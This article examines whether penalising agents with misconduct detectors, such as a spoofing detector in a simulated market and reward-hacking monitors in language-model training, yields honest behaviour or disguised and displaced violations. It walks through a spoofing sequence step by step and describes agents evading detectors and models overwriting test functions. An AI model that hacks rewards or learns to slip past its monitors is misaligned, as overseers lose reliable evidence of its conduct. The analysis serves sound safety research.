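# Penalising agents for resembling known misconduct, and whether it leads to new, undetected violations

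## What a misconduct detector is and how an agent is trained against one

A misconduct detector is a model trained on labelled examples of past misconduct to score how closely new behaviour resembles them. Financial regulators use such detectors to find market manipulation in trading records, and AI developers use them to find cheating in the output of language models. While a program is still learning, its developer can also subtract the detector's score from the program's reward, so that behaviour resembling known misconduct receives less reward. Researchers disagree about whether programs trained this way learn to behave well or to misbehave in ways the detector misses.

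Suppose a developer trains a program to trade a single stock and rewards it for profit, whether or not its trades are legal. The program might discover spoofing, the illegal practice of placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to give other traders a false picture of supply or demand. To guard against this, the developer collects thousands of order sequences labelled as spoofing or innocent and trains a detector on them. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, built this arrangement in a simulated market.

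### The order book and a spoofing sequence

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, the list of unfilled buy and sell orders. A trader submits a limit order, which names a quantity and the highest price the trader will pay or, for a sale, the lowest they will accept. If nobody will trade at that price, the order waits in the book. The best bid is the highest price among the waiting buy orders, and the best ask is the lowest price among the waiting sell orders. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) models the usual rules, under which a new order that matches a waiting one trades at the waiting order's price, and a cancelled order leaves the book.

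Traders can see the order book, and many of them treat a pile of buy orders as a sign that the price will rise. Spoofing exploits that inference, and Wang and Wellman note that it can work only to the extent that traders make it. The sequence below shows how spoofing could proceed when the best bid is $10.00 and the best ask is $10.02. The prices are invented, and the steps are those of the hand-written spoofer that Byrd used to generate examples.

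1. The spoofer buys 1,000 shares at $10.02.
2. The spoofer places buy orders for 20,000 shares at $9.99, just below the best bid, where everyone can see them but other buyers stand ahead in the queue.
3. Other traders see what looks like heavy demand and raise their own bids.
4. As the best bid climbs, the spoofer keeps moving the large orders up behind it, always cancelling before they can trade.
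5. When the best bid reaches $10.08, the spoofer sells the 1,000 shares and cancels the large orders.

The spoofer has made $60 before fees, at the expense of traders who believed the orders in the book were genuine. The same trick works in reverse, using large sell orders to push the price down.

No single step here is illegal, since traders buy, bid and cancel all day. The sequence matters, and Byrd gives an example in which the same eight actions look like spoofing in one sequence but not in another. In its guidance, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures and swaps markets, also interprets the ban as requiring intent to cancel before execution, so even reckless trading does not count as spoofing (CFTC, 2013). Cancelling in good faith is lawful. A spoof order may still be a violation if it is partly filled, and so may a single instance. To distinguish spoofing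 from lawful cancellation, the agency looks at the market context and the trader's pattern of activity.

A programmer would struggle to turn that behaviour into a rule. Byrd says "there are examples, but no programmable definition", which is why the detector is learned from examples. Real market surveillance is also moving towards AI. FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, redesigned eleven of its rule-based manipulation checks as eight deep-learning models, its staff explained in FINRA's *Deep Learning* (2022). The CFTC is building AI to police markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*, which covers a talk by the agency's chairman.

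The labelled examples are a detector's weak point because, however the developer obtains them, they cover only the kinds of misconduct that somebody has already thought of. FINRA's data scientists had plenty of labelled cases for some kinds of manipulation, but where they had few, they had to search for more or construct them. Byrd simulated a market, partly because public market data is anonymous, so nobody can use it to link two orders to the same trader.

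### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector's output is normally a number. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (Lin and Yang, 2025) describes a detector that compresses a sequence of order book snapshots into a vector and returns a single anomaly score. Someone has to choose a decision threshold, and the detector flags every sequence that scores above it.

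Two rates describe how well a detector works. The detection rate (also called recall or the true positive rate) is the share of real violations that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent behaviour that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. In the invented example below, a detector scores 10,000 order sequences, of which 100 are spoofing.

| Threshold | Spoofing flagged (of 100) | Innocent flagged (of 9,900) | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Share of alarms that are real |
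|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 990 | 95% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 495 | 85% | 5% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 99 | 60% | 1% | 38% |

The last column is low because spoofing is rare. Even a small fraction of 9,900 innocent sequences can outnumber the guilty ones. Lin and Yang ran into this with their best detector, which caught about 95% of the manipulation in its test data while only about 40% of its alarms were real. (They had inserted the manipulation themselves, into one day of Nasdaq data for three stocks, for want of enough real cases.)

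A regulator can tolerate false alarms, though they take up staff time. FINRA's staff review everything the models flag. In automated training, nobody reviews the alarms individually, and each false alarm reduces the reward for innocent behaviour.

Both rates also depend on the behaviour in the test set. A detection rate of 95% means that the detector caught 95% of the violations in that set. A penalty is meant to change how a trading program trades, and if it does, the old rate may be a poor guide to how well the detector works on the new trades.

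### How the score enters training

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and reward. Its policy gives the action it takes in each situation, or the odds of each action. After acting, the agent receives a number called a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions leading to high reward over time become more likely. To discover which actions those are, the agent must explore, which means sometimes taking actions that do not look best so far. One simple method is to act at random a certain share of the time. Through exploration, a trading agent that nobody has shown any manipulation could find the buy, bid, sell and cancel sequence. If the sequence leads to high reward, training reinforces it.

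The penalty changes what pays. In its simplest form the developer replaces the reward *r* with

*r′* = *r* − *λs*

where *s* is the detector's score for the behaviour, between 0 and 1, and *λ* is a weight that the developer chooses. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, use this formula to train a model that writes code. There are other designs. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compare a penalty in proportion to the score with a thresholded one, which subtracts a fixed amount from everything the detector flags, and with screening, which drops flagged examples from training altogether.

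How large must the weight be? Say that honest trading earns a reward of 1 and scores 0.05, while spoofing earns 3 and scores 0.9. Honest trading comes out ahead only if the difference in penalties exceeds the difference in rewards:

*λ* × (0.9 − 0.05) > 3 − 1

so *λ* must be above about 2.35. Below that, spoofing remains the better strategy even though the detector catches it nearly every time. With *λ* = 4, honest trading is worth 0.8 and spoofing is worth −0.6.

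But the agent may also find an altered form of spoofing. Suppose one earns 2.5 and scores only 0.1. At the same weight it is worth 2.1, well above honest trading. The agent can discover this without access to the detector, by trying the altered form once or twice during exploration, and the higher reward then reinforces it. Raising the weight to punish the original more heavily does not remove the advantage until *λ* reaches 30, and by then honest trading is worth −0.5, less than not trading at all.

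### The same arrangement in language models

Much of the experimental evidence comes from language models, where the misconduct is usually reward hacking. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In one of the environments that Wong and colleagues built, the model is supposed to solve programming problems but can instead overwrite the function that runs the tests.

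Two kinds of detector recur in this work. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's output for misconduct. The benchmark *RH-Detect* (2026) measures, among other things, how well language models judge misconduct without extra training. Detectors can look excellent on a fixed set of examples. On one such set, the best version of Jiang and colleagues' detector, which combines probes with simple features of the finished code, catches 99% of shortcuts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

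Training runs often also include KL regularisation, a term that penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, typically the one it started as. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Wong and colleagues use KL regularisation throughout. It discourages every change of behaviour, whether towards honest work or towards a better way of evading the detector.

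### Four possible results of a penalty

The developer wants compliance, meaning that the agent stops the misconduct and still does its task. The trading agent, for example, gives up spoofing and makes a smaller, honest profit. With the numbers above, this happens if honest trading, at 0.8, is the best option the agent finds during exploration.

The agent may instead learn to disguise the same violation so that the detector scores it as innocent. It could break its large orders into many small ones, or leave a few orders in place long enough to trade. Other traders would still see false demand, and under CFTC guidance an order that is partly filled can still be a violation.

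Displacement is a move to a different kind of violation that the detector was never meant to find. For example, a trading agent might stop spoofing and start trading heavily in the last minutes of the session to push the price at which contracts settle. The CFTC treats disruption of the closing period as a separate offence with its own standard of proof, and a detector trained only on spoofing has no examples of it. Some detectors can recognise kinds of violation that were missing from their training data, but they do so unevenly. When Jiang and colleagues withheld whole families of coding shortcuts from training, their detector still identified some almost perfectly but was clearly worse at recognising tampering with tests.

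Finally, performance can collapse. If the detector wrongly gives honest trading a score of 0.3, then at *λ* = 4 an honest trade is worth −0.2, and an agent that has found nothing better does best by not trading. In language models, Wong and colleagues call a run degenerated when the share of correct answers drops below half its level before training, and they class this as a way of hacking the detector.

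A developer who watches only the detector's score cannot tell success from any of the failures, because the score falls in every case. Before the penalty, the agent spoofs and its behaviour scores 0.9. Afterwards, the average score is 0.05 if the agent complies and 0.1 if it has learned to disguise its spoofing. The score is also low if the agent has switched to manipulating the close, because the detector does not take closing prices into account, and it is zero if the agent has stopped trading, because there are no orders to score.

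Probes add a further complication because they read the same network that training is changing. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) tested this by running detectors on the same responses, already labelled as hacking, after training had finished. The detector used in training no longer flagged any of them when the penalty had gone directly into the training loss, but the two detectors tested still flagged nearly all of them when it had gone into the reward.

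The developer needs other measurements to tell the four results apart. They can detect a collapse from profit or the share of tasks solved. They can detect disguise only with an independent check, which is a measure of actual behaviour or harm that is never used in training. One example is a count of large orders that the agent cancels just before it sells. That count would miss displacement. Detecting displacement takes either a check for the new violation, which somebody must first think of, or a measure of the damage itself, such as other traders' losses.

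### The question and three positions

The question is which of these results a penalty tends to produce, and under what conditions. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes the central worry as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. It cites earlier experiments, some of which support this worry and some of which count against it.

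Some argue that developers who can recognise a kind of misconduct should penalise it enough during training to outweigh what the agent gains from it, and improve the detector where it falls short. Critics who expect evasion answer that penalising the detector's score rewards anything that lowers the score, so a strong enough learner will end up committing the violations the detector misses. Others would use detectors only to examine the agent, not to train it, because a detector gives better evidence of what the agent does if it has never shaped the agent's behaviour.

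## The case for the penalty: a trading agent taught not to spoof

The argument for penalising resemblance starts with the weaknesses of the alternatives. A developer who suspects that a trading agent will learn to spoof could instead write a rule against it, remove the actions that make spoofing possible, or leave the problem to market surveillance.

Rules work for some offences. The statute that bans spoofing also forbids buying a contract for more than the lowest price on offer, and the CFTC counts this as a violation whatever the trader intended. With a few exceptions, a programmer could enforce that ban by comparing two prices. Spoofing, however, depends on intent, which order records don't contain. Taking away an agent's ability to cancel orders would stop it from spoofing, but would be too restrictive because cancelling orders is an ordinary part of lawful trading. Surveillance usually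 begins after other traders have lost money.

A learned penalty requires only examples, leaves every action available and takes effect before the agent reaches a real market. A penalty that prevents most of the harm, even if not all, is worth having, because without it the developer gets whatever an agent trained purely for profit learns to do. Byrd was concerned about honest developers whose agents learn to spoof by accident, and expected the method to work for any unwanted behaviour that a detector can learn to recognise.

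### The market and the detector

*ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) introduced the simulator that Byrd later used. It can run tens of thousands of trading programs, each with its own communication delay when sending orders to an exchange.

The victims of spoofing in this market are traders who follow the order book. Byrd, Hybinette and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Low Latency to Order Book Imbalance Trading Strategies*, describe how such a trader decides. It looks at the orders near the best prices and calculates

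*I* = shares in visible buy orders ÷ shares in all visible orders

The trader buys when *I* rises a set distance above 0.5 and sells when it falls the same distance below. With 10,000 shares on each side, *I* is 0.5. A new buy order for 2,500 shares raises it to 0.56, so a trader with a threshold of 0.55 buys. A fake order for 2,500 shares has the same effect as a genuine one. Byrd and colleagues found that these traders' profits depended more on how they ranked in speed than on the length of their delays. The other traders in the market estimate what the stock is worth and trade on that estimate.

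To produce training examples, Byrd ran the hand-written spoofer in this market and recorded sequences of 20 actions. This gave 2,611,707 labelled sequences, of which 84,666 (3.2%) were spoofing. Each action had four features: direction (buy or sell), relative price, quantity and type.

Byrd then tested which features the detector needed. Quantity alone caught 8% of the spoofing, and price alone did no better than guessing. Direction and action type together were almost perfect, and adding price and quantity brought no improvement, so Byrd dropped those two. The final detector was a convolutional neural network, which here looked for short patterns in time. On the test set it missed one spoofing window out of about 17,000 and raised 36 false alarms on about 505,000 windows without spoofing.

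Those figures are far better than Lin and Yang's on Nasdaq data, but the task was easier, because all the spoofing came from variations of one hand-written strategy. The test also could not reveal that, with the chosen features, a series of ten-share orders gets the same score as the same series with ten thousand shares in each order, although only the large orders would do much to move the price.

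### How the agent found spoofing

Byrd's agent used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. For every situation *s* and action *a*, the agent stores an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward it can expect from then on. After each action it corrects the estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, *α* sets the size of the correction and *γ* discounts later rewards. The max term is the value of the best action available next. Because of this term, the profit from a sale gradually raises the estimates for the steps that led to it, including placing orders that the agent later cancels. To explore, the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)).

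Byrd first checked that honest trading could be profitable. A fixed honest strategy earned $517 a day on average, while a fixed spoofing strategy earned $48,627. Byrd then trained a learning agent that could trade but could not place resting orders and cancel them. After ten simulated days of training, it earned $405 a day, lost money on only 5% of days and had a detector score of practically zero.

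Byrd then added resting orders and cancellations to the agent's options, with profit still the only goal. The agent learned to spoof and earned more than the hand-written spoofers at most of the order sizes Byrd tried, peaking at $120,997 a day with orders of 1,500 shares. Its average detector score was 0.755. This counts in the detector's favour, since the detector's training examples came only from the hand-written spoofer, not from this agent.

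### Two ways to use the score

Byrd's first method, reward shaping, changes the reward from which the agent learns:

*r′* = *r*(1 − *Θ*)

*Θ* is the detector's score for the agent's last 20 actions visible to the exchange. The reduction applies only when the agent closes a position at a profit. The agent keeps the whole reward at a score of 0 and none of it at a score of 1. Unlike the subtraction *r* − *λs*, this formula has no weight for the developer to choose, but it can never make spoofing worse than doing nothing.

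The penalty also works only if the detector is very confident. The unconstrained agent earned $61,764 a day with orders of 2,500 shares, while honest trading earned $517. If one score applied to the whole day's profit, honest trading would be worth more only when *Θ* exceeded 0.992. At 0.755, spoofing would still be worth about $15,000. The detector may well score ordinary spoofing above 0.992 at the moment of sale, but a variant that earned as much and scored 0.9 would keep a tenth of its profit, about twelve times what honest trading earns.

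The term "reward shaping" often refers to a bonus that speeds up learning without changing the goal. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which changes to a reward are certain to leave the best policy as it was. Apart from rescaling, the developer may add only the difference between the values that some fixed function gives to the new situation and the old one. Byrd deliberately chose a formula that does not take this form, because the most profitable policy in this market is to spoof. Ng and colleagues' guarantee therefore no longer applies, and the new best policy could be honest trading or a form of spoofing with a low score.

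The second method, reranking, leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent chooses. It picks each action with a probability proportional to

exp(*Q*(1 − *Θ*))

where *Θ* is the score that the agent's recent history would get with that action included. Suppose a flagged action has a *Q* of 3 and a score of 0.9, and an innocent one has a *Q* of 1 and a score of 0. Without the detector, the agent would pick the flagged action 88% of the time. Reranking cuts this to 33%.

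The formula backfires when *Q* is negative, because it raises the value of a flagged action towards zero. If the flagged action has a *Q* of −2 and the innocent one −1, reranking raises the flagged action's share from 27% to 69%. An agent that expects to lose money whatever it does would therefore become more likely to choose the behaviour its developer wants to prevent. Reward shaping would similarly shrink losses if Byrd had not limited it to profitable closings.

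Byrd's agent could repair the fault with a small change, multiplying exp(*Q*) by (1 − *Θ*). The flagged action's share in the last example would then drop to about 4%. Policy shaping, the method from which reranking descends, uses a similar multiplication. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues devised it for human feedback in *Policy Shaping*. A person labels the agent's actions right or wrong, and the algorithm turns the labels into a probability that each action is the best one. It then multiplies that probability by the agent's own probability for the action. Griffith and colleagues preferred this to a reward because any conversion of "that's wrong" into a number of points is arbitrary.

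Reward shaping also teaches the agent to estimate that detectable spoofing is unprofitable. With reranking, the agent still estimates that it is profitable, so the developer has to keep the detector running whenever the agent trades.

### What the penalty achieved

The table gives average daily profits in dollars. The last two columns cover the traders who follow the order book, with the fastest listed separately. The unconstrained agent's profit is for orders of 2,500 shares, but its detector score is an average over all the order sizes Byrd tried.

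| Agent | Profit | Detector score | Order-book traders | Fastest order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest strategy | 517 | 0.000 | −1,654 | 1,985 |
| Restricted agent | 405 | 0.000 | −1,776 | 2,123 |
| Fixed spoofing strategy | 48,627 | 0.842 | −158,853 | −14,827 |
| Unconstrained agent | 61,764 | 0.755 | −756,587 | −214,718 |
| Penalised, reward shaping | 19,987 | 0.072 | −86,130 | −10,882 |
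| Penalised, reranking | 21,871 | 0.043 | −83,964 | −12,070 |

Both penalties cut the detector score by at least 90% and left the agent with a good profit. They also eliminated the unconstrained agent's rare but very large losses, which Byrd suspected happened when its fake orders were accidentally filled. Reranking did slightly better than reward shaping on both score and profit, so reranking's trouble with negative values cannot have been the main influence on its results.

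The best evidence for the penalty is the drop in other traders' losses, shown in the fourth column. They fell by almost 90% from their level with the unconstrained agent, even though neither method used them in training. A developer choosing between these two agents should clearly prefer the penalised one. But the size of the improvement depends on the comparison. With orders of 750 shares, the unconstrained agent earned $23,644, about as much as the penalised agents, and order-book traders lost $118,565.

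### Did the penalised agents stop spoofing?

Byrd concludes that the agents earned high profits "without learning to spoof". But in the study, Byrd defines spoofing as a high score from the same detector that supplied the penalty, so an agent that had learned to evade the detector would also count as a success.

The rest of the table gives reason for doubt. The penalised agents earned about forty times as much as the honest ones, and order-book traders lost about fifty times as much to them. The fastest order-book trader made about $2,000 a day alongside an honest agent but lost about $11,000 or $12,000 alongside the penalised agents, close to its loss to the fixed spoofing strategy. Traders who rely on their own estimates of value lost about $30 a day in the honest markets, but gained $531 alongside the fixed spoofer and $227 to $263 alongside the penalised agents. Byrd says they gained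 under spoofing because order-book traders could no longer exploit them. The pattern is not conclusive, because the fastest trader made money when the unconstrained agent used orders of 750 or 1,000 shares.

The penalised agents may have been trading honestly. They could place resting orders and the restricted agent could not, so the restricted agent's $405 is not a fair measure of what honest trading can earn. Perhaps the penalised agents placed large orders, let many of them trade and cancelled the rest in good faith. Order-book traders would react to those orders as they do to fake ones, and could lose heavily without anyone deceiving them.

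Or the agents may still have spoofed occasionally. An average score of 0.043 could mean that about 4% of windows scored close to 1 and the rest close to 0. This probably does not account for all of the reranked agent's $21,871 profit. If profit rose in proportion to the score, an agent scoring 0.043 would earn about $3,500, or 6% of the $61,764 that the unconstrained agent earned with a score of 0.755. Occasional spoofing could explain the difference only if the agent chose unusually lucrative moments to spoof or benefited greatly from avoiding the unconstrained agent's worst losses.

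The remaining possibility is that the agent disguises its spoofing. This would be easier because the detector does not take quantity into account, so the agent could break up the telltale sequence with tiny harmless orders at almost no cost. The worry is realistic, because *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) describes another simulation in which a model learned to pass off spoofing as legitimate trading.

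Average scores and profits fit all of these explanations, but a log of the agent's orders could distinguish between them. If the agent traded honestly, many of its large orders would have stayed on the book long enough to be filled, and its cancellations would not cluster just after its own trades on the other side. If it spoofed occasionally, isolated windows would score near 1 and account for a large share of the profit. If it disguised its spoofing, the suspicious cancellations would appear in windows that scored near 0.

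An experiment from *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), which tests compliance controls on trading agents, could also help. It runs a trading strategy twice on the same market path, once with prices that respond to displayed orders and once with prices that do not. The difference in final wealth is what the strategy gains from moving the price. This should be most of a spoofer's profit, whereas a trader who earns the gap between buying and selling prices should do nearly as well in both runs. Large honest orders also move prices, so the measure cannot establish intent and would have to be used alongside the order log.

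This would reveal little about displacement, because Byrd's agent trades one stock with only a few actions and so has little opportunity to discover a different kind of violation.

### Penalties judged by human labels

Two studies outside finance used checks that did not depend on the detector. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), Nahian, Frazier and colleagues used a classifier trained on *Goofus and Gallant*, a children's comic strip about a badly behaved character and a model child. Byrd drew on this work. In three small text games, they compared multiplying the agent's reward by the classifier's output with reranking the agent's actions. They measured the results using their own labels for the games' actions, which they did not show to the agents.

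In one game, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery. An agent trained on the game's reward alone preferred the shortest route, which involved beating an informant and shooting the robbers. Agents with the multiplied reward almost always took the longer, peaceful route. The reranked agent favoured it less consistently because the classifier misjudged some of the descriptions. In another game, a post office clerk can stamp forms for reward or stop to help people. Agents with the multiplied reward hardly ever helped, because helping earned no reward to multiply. The reranked agent helped far more often but reached only about 40% of the best score.

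Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a larger test in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, using ten text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark whose annotations mark harmful choices. An agent trained only for points scored 162 for ethical violations, on a scale where random play scores 100. They trained another agent with a penalty that lowered the estimated value of any action a classifier predicted to be harmful. This agent scored 106 for violations and still earned 27.7% of the available points, compared with 29.7% for the first agent. All ten kinds of violation they tracked, including deception and spying, became less frequent.

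This is better evidence for the penalty than Byrd's detector scores, because the annotations determined what counted as a violation. But the setting is also easier, because the games offer a fixed menu of choices. An agent can pick a harmful option that the classifier misses, but it cannot invent a subtler version of one. Even in this easier setting, the penalised agent behaved no better than an agent playing at random.

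When Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents in the same games after training, killing and physical harm tended to change in the opposite direction from deception and spying. They attribute this to the way the games are written, where lying is often a milder alternative to killing. A developer who used a narrow penalty, such as one on killing alone, could therefore end up with more deception.

### Several detectors instead of one

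Byrd concedes that the guidance "can only inhibit behavior that it recognizes" and calls for more robust detectors. The proposed remedy is an ensemble of detectors for different kinds of misconduct, which regulators could recommend or require. Developers would also use simulations to learn how other traders might react to an agent.

How much an ensemble helps depends on how its detectors differ. In Byrd's market, adding a second detector that took order size into account would remove one obvious way to disguise spoofing. Ten detectors that used only direction and action type, all trained on the same hand-written spoofer, would probably miss mostly the same cases.

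In their later proposal, Kurshan and colleagues describe the original result a little differently, as "significantly reducing the appearance of such behaviors". They also propose detectors at several levels. Only the detector attached to the agent would directly influence what it learns. Another, at the trading firm, would combine the orders of all the firm's agents to catch spoofing divided among them. Regulators would run others that also track volatility, market efficiency and how well prices reflect information. These would refer suspicious patterns to human investigators.

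## The case that penalties select for what the detector misses

More detectors leave an agent fewer ways to misbehave without a penalty, but they are unlikely to leave none. Critics of the penalty argue that training will steer the agent towards whichever ways remain. Their argument has three premises:

1. Some misconduct earns the agent more than honest behaviour does, and the penalty leaves that gain in place.
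2. The detector has gaps, meaning that it seldom flags some of this profitable misconduct.
3. The agent's search can reach at least one of the gaps.

Training makes the behaviour that earns the most reward more likely, so if all three premises hold, the agent should learn misconduct that the detector misses. It can learn this by trial and error, without any intent to deceive.

Any of the premises can fail. If misconduct earns nothing extra, as with spoofing in a market where nobody trades on the order book, the agent has no incentive to exploit a gap in the detector. If the detector has no gaps and rarely flags honest behaviour, a large enough penalty makes honesty the best strategy. And if the agent never comes across a gap, it is never rewarded for exploiting one. The penalty then works, but it could stop working if the developer trains a more capable agent, lets it explore for longer or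 gives it more actions.

### Four strategies under a rising penalty

In the invented example below, a trading agent has four strategies. Each has a gain and a probability that the detector flags it, and the agent's reward is the gain minus *λ* times that probability. The last four columns give the reward for different values of *λ*.

| Strategy | Gain | Detection probability | *λ* = 1 | *λ* = 5 | *λ* = 50 | *λ* = 150 |
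|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known misconduct | 5 | 0.95 | 4.05 | 0.25 | −42.5 | −137.5 |
| Disguised misconduct | 3 | 0.10 | 2.90 | 2.50 | −2.0 | −12.0 |
| Novel violation | 2 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 1.95 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Honest trading | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At *λ* = 1 the agent does best to carry on with the known misconduct. At 5 it does best to disguise it, at 50 to switch to the novel violation, and only at 150 to trade honestly. Two strategies are worth the same when the difference in their gains equals *λ* times the difference in their detection probabilities, which gives the switching points:

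- from known to disguised misconduct at (5 − 3) ÷ (0.95 − 0.10) ≈ 2.4
- from disguised misconduct to the novel violation at (3 − 2) ÷ (0.10 − 0.01) ≈ 11
- from the novel violation to honest trading at (2 − 1) ÷ (0.01 − 0) = 100

When *λ* is below 100, the agent breaks the rules all the time, but the share of violations that the detector flags falls from 95% to 10% and then to 1% as *λ* rises. A developer who raised *λ* from 1 to 50 would eliminate almost 99% of the alarms without preventing any violations. However, the agent's gain would fall from 5 to 2, and the penalty would still do some good if the harm to other traders fell with it.

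Byrd's reward shaping, which multiplies profit by one minus the detector's score, would also favour disguise here. If the detection probabilities are used as scores, disguised misconduct earns a reward of 2.7, compared with 1.98 for the novel violation and 1 for honest trading.

Suppose the detector, which so far has never flagged honest trading, now flags it 2% of the time. Honest trading is then worth 1 − 0.02*λ*, and the novel violation is worth 2 − 0.01*λ*. The violation is worth more at *λ* = 0, and raising *λ* lowers the value of honest trading twice as fast, so honest trading is never the better choice. At *λ* = 50, honest trading is worth nothing, while the violation is still worth 1.5. Above *λ* = 200, both are worth less than nothing, and the agent does best by not trading.

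This gives a general test of whether any penalty weight can work. Let a violation have gain *g* and detection probability *p*, and let honest trading have gain *h* and false-positive rate *f*. Honest trading has to beat the violation and also beat doing nothing:

*λ*(*p* − *f*) > *g* − *h*  and  *λf* < *h*

If *f* is above zero, some value of *λ* satisfies both conditions only if

*p*/*f* > *g*/*h*

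If a violation pays twice as much as honest trading, the detector must be more than twice as likely to flag it as to flag honest trading. For the novel violation, this requires a false-positive rate below 0.5%.

### Which errors an agent can exploit

Whether an agent can exploit a detector's errors depends on the kind of error as well as the rate. Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of the spoofing in a test set. The first misses 10% at random, while the second misses the 10% in which the spoofer splits a large order into small ones. Suppose also that spoofing gains 5, that splitting orders doesn't reduce that gain, and that *λ* is 10. Every form of spoofing is then worth −4 on average against the first detector. Spoofing with split orders is still worth 5 against the second, so an agent that tries it will learn to keep doing it.

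*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies the same distinction in verifiers, programs that check a language model's answers during training. A verifier that accepts a wrong answer is like a detector that misses a violation. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if its probability also depends on another property of the response, such as a keyword or the format. Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that a model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

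Random errors only weaken the penalty. If a detector flags 90% of misconduct and 5% of honest behaviour, the average penalty is 0.85*λ* higher for misconduct than for honest behaviour, and the developer can make up for the errors by raising *λ* by about 18%. Gupta and Joshi use the same difference, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, to measure how much of the training signal remains under random errors. When the difference is negative, as it is for the novel violation and honest trading above, the penalty favours misconduct. In the language-model experiments they survey, random errors mostly slowed learning, while errors that a model could learn to trigger sometimes ruined it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that models exploited verifiers that were too lenient.

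A trained detector normally gives the same input the same score every time, so even an isolated miss will recur if the agent can repeat the behaviour exactly. Exact repetition is hard in a market where other traders' orders keep changing. A broad blind spot, such as the insensitivity to order size in Byrd's detector, is much easier to hit.

The size of a detector's errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, in which very large ones are extremely rare, pushing the measure up does little damage. If very large errors are common enough, the cases that score best on the measure can be worse on the true goal. Small errors about most behaviour could therefore matter little, but a detector could still fail by giving a few serious violations a score near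 zero.

### Goodhart's law and the nearest unblocked strategy

The general idea is much older than learned detectors. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity usually breaks down when somebody puts pressure on it to control something. A misconduct detector relies on the regularity that behaviour with a low score is usually innocent. This may hold well in the labelled examples, where nobody was rewarding low scores, but the penalty puts pressure on it by favouring behaviour that scores low.

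Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which such a regularity can break down. In the regressional form, selecting for low scores also selects behaviour that scores low by luck, because every imperfect measure contains some noise. In the extremal form, selection moves behaviour outside the range where anyone observed the regularity, so a novel violation could escape the detector. In the causal form, someone changes the measure without changing what it is supposed to measure, as when a teacher raises grades without improving learning. In the adversarial form, another party with its own goals responds to the measure.

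A penalty in training closely matches one adversarial case, the cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Manheim and Garrabrant write the agent's new goal as its old goal plus the regulator's measure. The penalised reward *r* − *λs* has the same form, since it adds a reward for looking innocent to a goal that still rewards misconduct. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reserves "adversarial" for a model that actively manipulates the measure, and judges the models in its experiments too weak for that, but the cobra effect needs only an incentive and a way to respond to it.

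Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied the idea to penalties and called the result the nearest unblocked strategy. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, illustrates it with a thought experiment. Programmers build an AI to make people happy and discover that it plans to give them heroin. They penalise that, and it plans to use cocaine instead. They penalise drugging people by force, and eventually it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. Each penalty seems to work until the AI becomes capable enough to think of something else.

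The entry contrasts this with noughts and crosses, where a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square serves the same purpose. In a complicated setting, nobody can check every alternative. A commenter called Paul replies that nobody sensible would choose the design the entry criticises, because maximising one thing while penalising the known bad ways of getting it "looks totally doomed". But Byrd's trading agent has roughly this design, as do the coding models that Wong and colleagues penalised.

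"Nearest" is slightly misleading, since an agent that considered every option would choose the most rewarding one, however much it differed from the old strategy. In the four-strategy example, disguise comes first because it keeps more of the gain. Similarity matters when the agent has to find its options by trial and error, because it is more likely to discover a small variation of what it already does.

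### Evasion by spammers, smugglers and taxpayers

Spam filtering provided early experimental support. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled it as a game in which the spammer looks for the easiest changes that will get a message past the filter, and makes them only if the message is worth the effort. The filter scored each message by its words, and in one version of the game the spammer could add up to 20 words. The filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the spammer adapted and all 481 afterwards. When Dalvi and colleagues rebuilt the filter to account for the spammer's strategy, it missed only 93.

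That recovery relied on knowing how the spammer would respond. When both sides kept adapting, the filter's performance swung between two levels. The filter began to treat words the spammer overused as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and after a while the filter stopped treating them that way.

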